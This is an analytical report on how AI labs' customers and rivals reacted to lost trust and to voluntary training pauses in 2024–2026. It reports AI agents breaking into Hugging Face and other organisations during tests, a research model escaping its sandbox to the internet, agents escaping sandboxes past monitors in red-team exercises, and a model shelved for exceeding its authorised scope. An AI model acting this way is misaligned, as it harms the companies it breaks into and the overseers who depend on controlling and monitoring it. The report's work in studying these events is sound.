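xAI did not rent out its chips because it had decided to slow down for safety's sake, so this is not a case of unilateral restraint. But a lab that paused pretraining would also have chips to spare, and would face the same temptation. At prices like these, keeping them idle could cost it billions of dollars a month. It could use them to run safety tests or serve existing customers instead, and its pause would then give rivals no extra computing power. If it rented them out, it would be paying for its own restraint by helping a competitor catch up.

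## 2024 to 2026: what customers and rivals did when a developer lost trust

A lab's freedom to set its own pace depends on how quickly customers, staff and investors would leave if it slowed down, and whether they would come back. Before the summer of 2026, frontier labs had paused too rarely for anyone to measure this directly. But several developers suddenly lost trust after a scandal, a disappointing model or a dispute with a government, and what happened to their business gives a rough idea of how easily customers leave.

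A scandal is a milder test than a long pause because it doesn't make the product worse. A lab that stops training for a year has to sell an ageing model against newer ones. Meta's weak model of 2025 and the temporary loss of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 are closer to a long pause.

| Developer and date | What damaged trust | Main loss | How long it lasted | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
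| Stability AI, 2023–24 | Unpaid bills and doubts about its founder | Its best-known researchers and its lead in open image models | Still lasting | Black Forest Labs |
| Inflection AI, March 2024 | Doubts about its business, without a scandal | Its founders and most of its staff | Permanent | Microsoft |
| Meta, April 2025 | A weak model and a misleading test entry | Standing among developers | About a year | Chinese open-weight labs |
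| Anthropic, February 2026 | A Pentagon blacklisting | Military contracts | At least several months | OpenAI and other military suppliers |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Its own Pentagon contract | Some consumers | Unclear after the first days | Claude, at least briefly |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A government order that took its best models offline | Access to those models | Three weeks at most | No clear winner |
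| OpenAI, July 2026 | A break-in by its own agents | Nothing visible in revenue or users | – | No clear winner |

Something else was going on in every case, often the launch of a popular new model.

### Stability AI and Inflection AI lose their researchers

Stability AI, a London company, became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. It soon raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. But people could run the model on their own computers without paying the company. The Information reported that in the first quarter of 2024 the company took in less than $5 million, lost more than $30 million and owed close to $100 million, largely to cloud providers.

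Forbes reported in 2023 that Emad Mostaque, the founder and chief executive of Stability AI, had exaggerated his own record and the company's partnerships. Mostaque disputed the report. In March 2024 several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion resigned, and he resigned within days.

Investors put about $80 million into Stability AI that June and creditors forgave most of its debt, so the company survived, but it lost its lead. Its next model drew complaints for generating mangled human bodies. Some of the researchers who had left founded Black Forest Labs, which released a strong competitor, Flux, in August. xAI built Flux into its Grok chatbot the same month. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both gave away versions of their models, so users could switch without cancelling anything.

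On 19 March 2024 Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI, left for Microsoft, although Inflection had had no scandal. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and its chatbot, Pi, had about six million monthly users by March 2024, when ChatGPT had around 100 million weekly users. On 7 March Inflection had claimed that its latest model came close to GPT-4 after using 40% as much computing power in training.

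Pi still had its users, but its founders had evidently concluded that a chatbot of that size could not earn enough to fund frontier models. At both companies, the researchers left before customers had much time to react and kept building models elsewhere, so there is no sign that either collapse slowed frontier development.

### Meta pays for a second attempt

Meta released two of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers soon noticed that Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation. The version they could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied training on test questions. It delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and never released it.

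Llama's users paid Meta little or nothing, so the damage was mostly to Meta's reputation. Developers who wanted open-weight models turned to Chinese ones, and by late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models had more downloads than Llama on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Qwen was improving quickly, so it might have overtaken Llama even without the LMArena affair.

Mark Zuckerberg responded by spending more. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence group. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. It could afford this because it took in about $200 billion that year, almost all from advertising. Shareholders could not stop Zuckerberg because he held a majority of the votes.

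Wang's group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. The model made Meta competitive again, but Meta did not offer it for download, so it did little for the software developers who had relied on Llama. Catching up took Meta about twelve months and many billions of dollars, which is a useful estimate of what an AI developer needs to recover after falling behind. Very few AI developers could have paid for that without customers.

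### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the department and Anthropic negotiated a renewal, the department wanted both restrictions removed, and Anthropic refused.

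On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Shortly afterwards Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The United States typically reserves that label for companies from countries it views as adversaries (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*, 2026). The formal designation followed within a week (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, 2026).

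Most of Anthropic's business depended on how widely the order applied. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. Amodei replied that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Amazon and Google both supply the military, and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through their cloud services. On Hegseth's reading, both would have had to drop Anthropic, which would have lost that sales channel and the computing power it rented from them.

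Anthropic sued, and its executives described the damage in court filings, which Reuters summarised in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (The Standard). They expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and planned defence contracts. A financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, another customer paused a $15 million one, and talks with financial institutions over about $180 million ran into trouble. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, roughly as many as had contacted it about OpenAI in November 2023. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, thought the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

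The executives were trying to convince a judge that the harm was severe, so their estimates are probably at the high end. Yet $150 million was only about 1% of Anthropic's run rate. Rao's much larger figure depended on many customers adopting Hegseth's reading of the order, and apparently most did not.

Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion on 12 February and more than $30 billion on 6 April. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic on track for nearly $20B annual revenue run rate* (2026), a secondary source, gives an early March figure between the two. If all three figures are about right, the run rate rose by roughly $300 million a day both before and after that report, which came out five days after the blacklisting. Percentage growth slowed, which is normal for a company that has just doubled in size.

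Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices, tracks the share of its American business customers that pay each AI supplier. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that Anthropic's share rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, its first full month under the designation. It had gained about five points in February. In April it reached 34.4% and passed OpenAI, which fell to 32.3%.

These data show who pays but not how much, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. Many of Ramp's customers are start-ups and small companies, which rarely have military contracts and so had little reason to fear the order. Anthropic might have done much worse in a sample of large defence suppliers.

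It also helped that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was winning customers before the dispute began, and that a judge temporarily blocked the designation, which made the threat less credible. Investors also kept backing Anthropic, putting in $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion.

The lasting damage was in military work. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a contract to supply the Pentagon's classified systems (Kahn, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The designation was still before a federal appeals court in June, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026).

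Anthropic gave up some revenue to keep a safety rule, and its other customers did not punish it. That weakens the claim that competition makes such rules impossible to keep. But the rule did those customers no harm, whereas a slower training schedule would have given them a worse product.

### Consumers turn against ChatGPT

OpenAI's contract angered some of its users, who started a boycott called QuitGPT. Daily estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, show that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, and that one-star reviews rose 775% (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude's downloads rose 51% that Saturday. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the top American app the same day.

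The change in use was probably less dramatic than the percentages sound. A 295% rise means about four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but Sensor Tower did not publish the number for either day. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but part of that was probably the usual weekend drop, since the number was only 2% lower than on the previous Saturday. Visits to its American website fell more clearly, by 17% compared with the previous Sunday.

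Claude had also been climbing the rankings in Apple's American app store before the dispute, from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users, so Claude could grow a lot by drawing away a very small share of them.

There is little evidence on how long this lasted. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported that by the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the monthly users of AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. ChatGPT had started the year above 50%. But Google had no part in the February dispute, and Shah's *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow* (2026) lists other reasons users may have left, including advertisements in ChatGPT and the end of OpenAI's video app, Sora.

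ChatGPT also kept growing. Its monthly users rose 62% from the previous year, while Claude's rose 640% from a much smaller base. In June, ChatGPT reached one billion monthly app users. So it lost share of a growing market. None of the published figures show whether the people who deleted it in February came back.

### Up to three weeks without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The US government then ordered the company to block foreign nationals from its top models. Jan Karstens, technology chief of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Newsbeast reported that the Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on two Anthropic models at the end of June, so customers were without them for three weeks at most.

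Karstens said that teams which had planned for a supplier to disappear overnight barely noticed, while everyone else had to rush to adapt. Earlier, the software company Zapier had surveyed 500 American executives, and 47% said their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. Anthropic still sold its older models that June, so customers could switch to those or to another company's.

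Anthropic's revenue suffered no obvious damage. Its sales for April to June were more than 140% above the previous quarter's, and its run rate was $65 billion by the end of July. The suspension came too late in the quarter to affect quarterly sales much, but a large loss of customers should have been visible in the July run rate.

This evidence is useful for a lab considering a short delay, because its customers would also have to use an older model for a few weeks. It is less useful for a long delay. Customers knew the government had caused the interruption and could expect Anthropic to end it as soon as possible. They might be less patient with a supplier that voluntarily withdrew its best product and would not say when it would return.

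### OpenAI's revenue after the July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's sales grew faster in the following months, though they should have suffered if businesses avoid suppliers they consider unsafe.

| Measure | Before or around the breach | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $6.7 billion (April to June) | $10 billion (July to September) |
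| Growth over the previous quarter | 18% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion (April to June) | $10.9 billion (July to September) |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | Just under 1 billion (late July) | 1.2 billion (November) |
| Valuation | $852 billion (spring) | $1.25 trillion (autumn funding round) |

OpenAI was already having a poor year before the breach. It had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). Its second-quarter growth disappointed some investors, and *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen* (Outlook Business) attributed Anthropic's revenue lead largely to Claude Code.

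OpenAI told investors that growth picked up after it launched new models in July, the same month as the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* also mentions steep price cuts and tools that automate office work. Any harm from the breach was therefore smaller than the combined effect of better models and lower prices, but its size can't be determined from the revenue totals. OpenAI might have sold more or charged more without the breach. The growth was also expensive, since OpenAI's operating loss increased, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

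Business customers accounted for most of the increase. Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, business sales had doubled in a quarter to half of revenue, while consumer sales had grown 20%. These figures imply about $2.5 billion in added business revenue and $800 million in added consumer revenue, which fits the reported totals. Friar credited programming and cybersecurity products in particular, so companies were apparently willing to buy security software from OpenAI just after its agents had broken into another company.

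Reported figures for OpenAI's run rate differ. A press report in late September, based on unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion, while Friar put it at about $50 billion in November. An unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI had stopped counting sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, which would explain the gap. Anthropic counts such sales, so its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $10 billion.

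### Why customers stay, and when they leave

Many businesses buy from several AI suppliers. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, about 79% of Anthropic's customers in January 2026 also paid OpenAI, and the share of all businesses paying both had doubled in a year to 16%. Anthropic was therefore growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second supplier. Using more than one supplier reduces the effect of a scandal, because a worried company can try a rival without leaving its current supplier.

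Losses are harder to see when companies pay more than one lab. A company can move nearly all its work to Claude and keep a few ChatGPT subscriptions, and Ramp will still count it as a customer of both. A lab's customer count can therefore stay high for months after much of the money has gone elsewhere.

About 4% of each supplier's business customers cancelled every month. If that rate held, almost 40% would leave within a year. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's models and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, as minimal. In April OpenAI's adoption fell 2.9 percentage points, a loss of about one in twelve of its paying businesses on Ramp.

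Consumers can switch even faster, since they only have to install another app. Their saved conversations and preferences give them some reason to stay, but by the time of the boycott Claude could import memory from other assistants. Consumers reacted to OpenAI's military contract within a day, whereas companies have budgets, security reviews and contracts that slow them down. But most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so a boycott that looks large in the app rankings may cost OpenAI little revenue.

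A rival can take customers only if it has enough chips to serve them. By the spring of 2026, Claude users were complaining of frequent outages and usage limits, and Ramp expected the SpaceX deal to relieve Anthropic's chip shortage. If OpenAI had lost a quarter of its customers that March, Anthropic could not have served them all properly. A chip shortage among its rivals therefore protects a lab that slows down, at least until they rent more.

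OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft and more than $300 billion of data-centre capacity from Oracle, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Revenue Growth Reportedly Slows As Anthropic Pulls Ahead*. Suppliers who expect that much money have good reason to help OpenAI through a bad quarter. But many long contracts between labs and cloud companies require the lab to pay whether or not it has the revenue.

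Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in spending commitments at the end of September, nearly all for computing. These commitments make a long pause much more expensive, because the lab could not simply cut its costs until it was ready to start again.

Customers seem to care most about whether the product is good. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though it had no scandal comparable to OpenAI's that July. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular Claude models, worries about how long Anthropic kept customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the slowdown was surely due to Anthropic's size, since few companies can more than double every quarter. But if his explanation is even partly right, a few months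 of weaker models hurt Anthropic's growth more visibly than the Pentagon had.

Customers tolerated a blacklisting and a break-in while the models were good. A lab that paused for long would no longer have good models, so it could lose those customers.

### What separated the firms that recovered

The developers that recovered had money for their next model. Meta had advertising revenue. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, most of what it had ever raised. OpenAI was losing more than it earned, but investors had supplied $11 billion of its new funding round by November. Stability AI's rescuers offered about $80 million, which kept the company alive but did not fund another attempt at the lead. The seriousness of the scandal does not explain who recovered. OpenAI recovered even though its break-in harmed another company, while Inflection did not recover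 despite having done nothing scandalous.

The survivors also kept enough of the people who could build that model, or hired new ones. Several senior executives left OpenAI in 2026, but the best-known, such as former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, worked on the business side. Stability AI and Inflection lost their researchers. Money and staff are hard to separate because researchers want chips and investors want researchers to back, so once either group doubts the company, the other has more reason to leave.

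Anthropic and OpenAI also had popular products when they ran into trouble. The table is weak evidence that AI companies in general survive a loss of trust, because four of its seven cases come from these two labs, and Meta is larger than either. Press coverage, app tracking and investor reports make a large firm's recovery visible. A start-up that loses its only big customer after a security failure may close without appearing in any of these sources.

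Size also helps a company recover, so it would be wrong to credit the recovery to what managers did after the shock. Judging from the record, the largest labs could probably withstand a delay of several weeks. A smaller developer with a few months of cash could reasonably expect the same delay to end its chances of staying at the frontier.

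## Summer to December 2026: labs that slowed on their own, and what rivals did

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down several times in 2026 while their competitors were free to continue. Some slowdowns affected only releases, as Anthropic's delay of its first chatbot did in 2022, but in others the lab stopped some of its training. Most lasted a few weeks.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Who decided | Outside check |
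|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | General release of Anthropic's Mythos | About four months | Its skill at finding software vulnerabilities | Anthropic | Partners had the model by April |
| Summer | Some of Anthropic's riskier training, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks | Break-ins by AI agents | Anthropic, after incidents | None published |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks (longer for its largest planned run) | Risks of developing and testing stronger models internally | OpenAI, after an incident | None published |
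| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI, after an incident | None published |
| Late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI, after internal tests | The missing release is visible, the tests are not |
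| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Anthropic, without an incident | None for the original date |
| From November | General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse | Anthropic | Release dates are visible |
| From November | Use of each new frontier Claude model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | Time to study the model first | Anthropic | Possibly evaluators inside the company |

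The table leaves out slowdowns that a developer did not choose, or did not choose for safety. The US government caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, which the blog post *AI #173* counted as a pause in the deployment of frontier capabilities. Google missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Meta had failed to release Llama 4 Behemoth the year before, but both companies seemed to be having trouble keeping up. xAI rented chips to Anthropic, but as a commercial deal.

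### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August, about a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets a score for each attempt, on models it intended to deploy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI spent the two-week pause hardening its research environments and monitoring more of what its models did there. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources into safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the slowdown.

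In September, about a month after that announcement, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had just spent two weeks securing such environments and had decided for itself that it was ready to resume. The incident is a good reason to want somebody outside the company to help decide when training restarts, though it doesn't prove the August pause was too short. A capable model may find a mistake that nobody would have caught with another month of work.

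In the second, broader pause, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped its own staff from running them. It applied the pause only to its most capable models, so research on smaller ones could continue.

OpenAI described the repairs on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments, then had teams of AI agents try to break out. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They used these to escape their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites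 use. OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI found and fixed weaknesses in 11 days, but it is harder to say how much safer its systems became. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI systems, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

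OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October, three weeks before the October announcement. During those weeks, someone following its public statements could easily have believed the pause was still in force.

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was also shelving a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

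### Anthropic's delays and Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's longest delay began before any of these incidents. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes an October message in which Dario Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index throughout those months, but the index covers only released models. If Amodei is right, Anthropic was ahead for part of that time. Its researchers could use Mythos before its release, so the delay may not have slowed their work on the next model.

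In the summer Anthropic also halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, after Claude models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. It announced this at the end of August, becoming the second leading lab to disclose such a pause, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

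On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that since about that summer AI had been drastically speeding up progress by helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown agents working together on attacks nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if it was as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the break-in had been its own.

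He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he thought researchers could make good use of extra time, and that spending another year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

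Amodei discussed the delay of Anthropic's next training run in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the essay as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models. He wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

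Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights (the trained parameters) harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also replacing outside software with its own and checking whether major new algorithms would make models harder to monitor.

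The staff moves could slow Anthropic more than the change of date. A lab that postpones a training run can catch up later if its researchers use the delay to prepare a better one, but researchers who have been moved to security aren't doing that preparation.

Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt. This rule applies to each new frontier model, so it could slow Anthropic's development for as long as the company keeps it, whereas the six-week delay happens once. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

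### Who ordered the slowdowns

No public account attributes any of these decisions to a board, a trust or a safety committee. OpenAI's managers paused training after its models escaped from their test environments. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to delay the November run, without naming Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely exception, because OpenAI shelved it for a safety reason and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release. But managers could have made the same decision after reading the test results, and it is unclear from the press reports who made it.

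These cases are therefore weak evidence about formal governance arrangements, but better evidence that a lab's leaders can slow its work, which the strong competition view denies. OpenAI's two pauses are the weaker examples, since almost any company would stop work temporarily after its product had broken into another company or escaped its controls. Continuing might have led to lawsuits, new regulation or another break-in, so pausing was probably in OpenAI's commercial interest too.

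Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to explain that way, because no incident at Anthropic preceded it. The Hugging Face break-in had clearly influenced Amodei, but it had happened months earlier at a competitor, and other labs had the same information. This suggests that who runs a lab affects its pace. We would learn whether the lab's governance rules also matter only if a board ordered a pause that the chief executive did not want.

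Staff also pushed for slower development. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July asking for a mechanism to slow AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs agreed on shared safety standards.

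A lab that went too fast could therefore lose researchers, as OpenAI had in 2024, which made a short pause less of a disadvantage. In September 2026, Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with several other labs, though some might refuse. According to the same report, he had already talked with White House officials in July about the need to pace AI development.

### What the labs say it cost them

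NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI did not quantify it. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Greg Brockman, OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident. This presumably delayed some new features.

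Revenue is a poor measure of what OpenAI lost by pausing. Its sales grew by nearly half in the quarter that contained both pauses, but customers were paying for models it had already trained. Lost training time would mostly affect what OpenAI could sell months later.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the typical lead is about three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, so he is right by that standard. But the delay is small compared with the year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the risk, since it would take almost nine such delays to gain one year.

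Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is more doubtful still. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, and in his model that research accounts for most of the progress.

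Both companies have reason to make their sacrifices sound large. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and a sacrifice that only OpenAI makes supports the case for requiring rivals to do the same. Amodei used Anthropic's delay to support his case for legislation. Neither company has published the information an outsider would need to check how much it gave up, such as the computing time it left unused or its original release dates.

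Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos was probably the most expensive of these slowdowns. Anthropic seems to have been ahead at the time, and during the delay OpenAI released two models that set records on Epoch's index. A lab that holds back a finished model loses sales it could have made immediately, whereas the sales lost by postponing a training run are months away and harder to predict.

### What rivals did

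Meta showed no sign of following OpenAI in August. PYMNTS described OpenAI as slowing down and Meta as speeding up. Meta had released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, and Zuckerberg had called for lower American barriers to such models. OpenAI announced its pause eight days later, so Meta was carrying out plans it already had.

Zuckerberg was more equivocal in September. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, but said Meta had itself delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If so, Meta also showed some restraint, although nothing links its delay to OpenAI's.

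Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Google was evidently still moving quickly at the stage Amodei considered most dangerous.

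These releases are weak evidence that Google took advantage of the other labs' pauses. It must have begun training the models well before OpenAI's September pause, and Anthropic first disclosed its delay in late October, only about three weeks before Neon came out. A self-reported first place in one category of benchmark is also weak evidence of an overall lead. Stronger evidence of a response would be a training run that Google enlarged or brought forward after learning that its competitors had slowed. Outsiders are unlikely to hear of such a decision for months, if ever.

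Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait for each other either. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, days after Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the third day of OpenAI's 11-day pause and ten days after Amodei's first essay. It ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index, with a score of 58. The model must have been nearly finished when the essay appeared, so releasing it did not contradict what Amodei had written about future training. But it meant that customers who wanted the newest model during OpenAI's pause could get it from Anthropic.

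Rivals copied some of Anthropic's other commitments more readily than its delays. OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access Anthropic does. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei noted that the accord's recommended steps were similar to his own. These measures cost much less than pausing training, and a lab can adopt them without falling behind.

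OpenAI also published a statement on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI must continue building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, they proposed that the limits change over time and that a developer be required to show it has adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

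OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. OpenAI considers this its closest approximation to a model's IQ and decided to publish its own progress on the measure, although the numbers are commercially sensitive. If other labs did the same, a lab that paused could see whether its rivals were racing ahead. OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Brockman warned that monitoring was getting harder because advanced models may do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning.

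### Whether the frontier slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra set a record and the frontier was still rising slightly faster than its longer-term trend. But OpenAI had done most of the training behind Astra before the August pause, so its score cannot show how the pauses affected progress.

Later scores would hardly be more informative. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which corresponds to about one index point. That effect and the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay are both well within the margin of error for a single top model. Anthropic's delay will affect the index only in 2027, when the postponed model comes out or would have come out. By then, faster research or a better training method could easily hide the effect.

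It is also unclear whether Anthropic was in the lead when it delayed. Opus 5.5 was first on Artificial Analysis's general index in late September, GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch's, and Google then released its Gemini 4 models. If Anthropic was slightly behind, its delay did not directly hold back the frontier. If its next model was about to take the lead, the delay could have set the frontier back by up to six weeks.

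Mythos is a better candidate for a delay that held back the public frontier, though it did not hold back the frontier inside the labs. The public got Anthropic's strongest models in June instead of some time after February, and they immediately topped Epoch's index. But OpenAI's two record-setting models of that spring may already have matched the February version of Mythos, in which case the public waited less than four months for that level of capability.

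### Whether the November delay was real

Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. Tech Trenches argues that this makes the delay impossible to audit, since Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the supposed delay.

The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and which improves capabilities, and many projects do both. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more useful. A team under pressure would be tempted to call such a project safety research and start on the first day.

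Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested a more innocent explanation than deception. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The date could then have moved without changing how much work the lab did.

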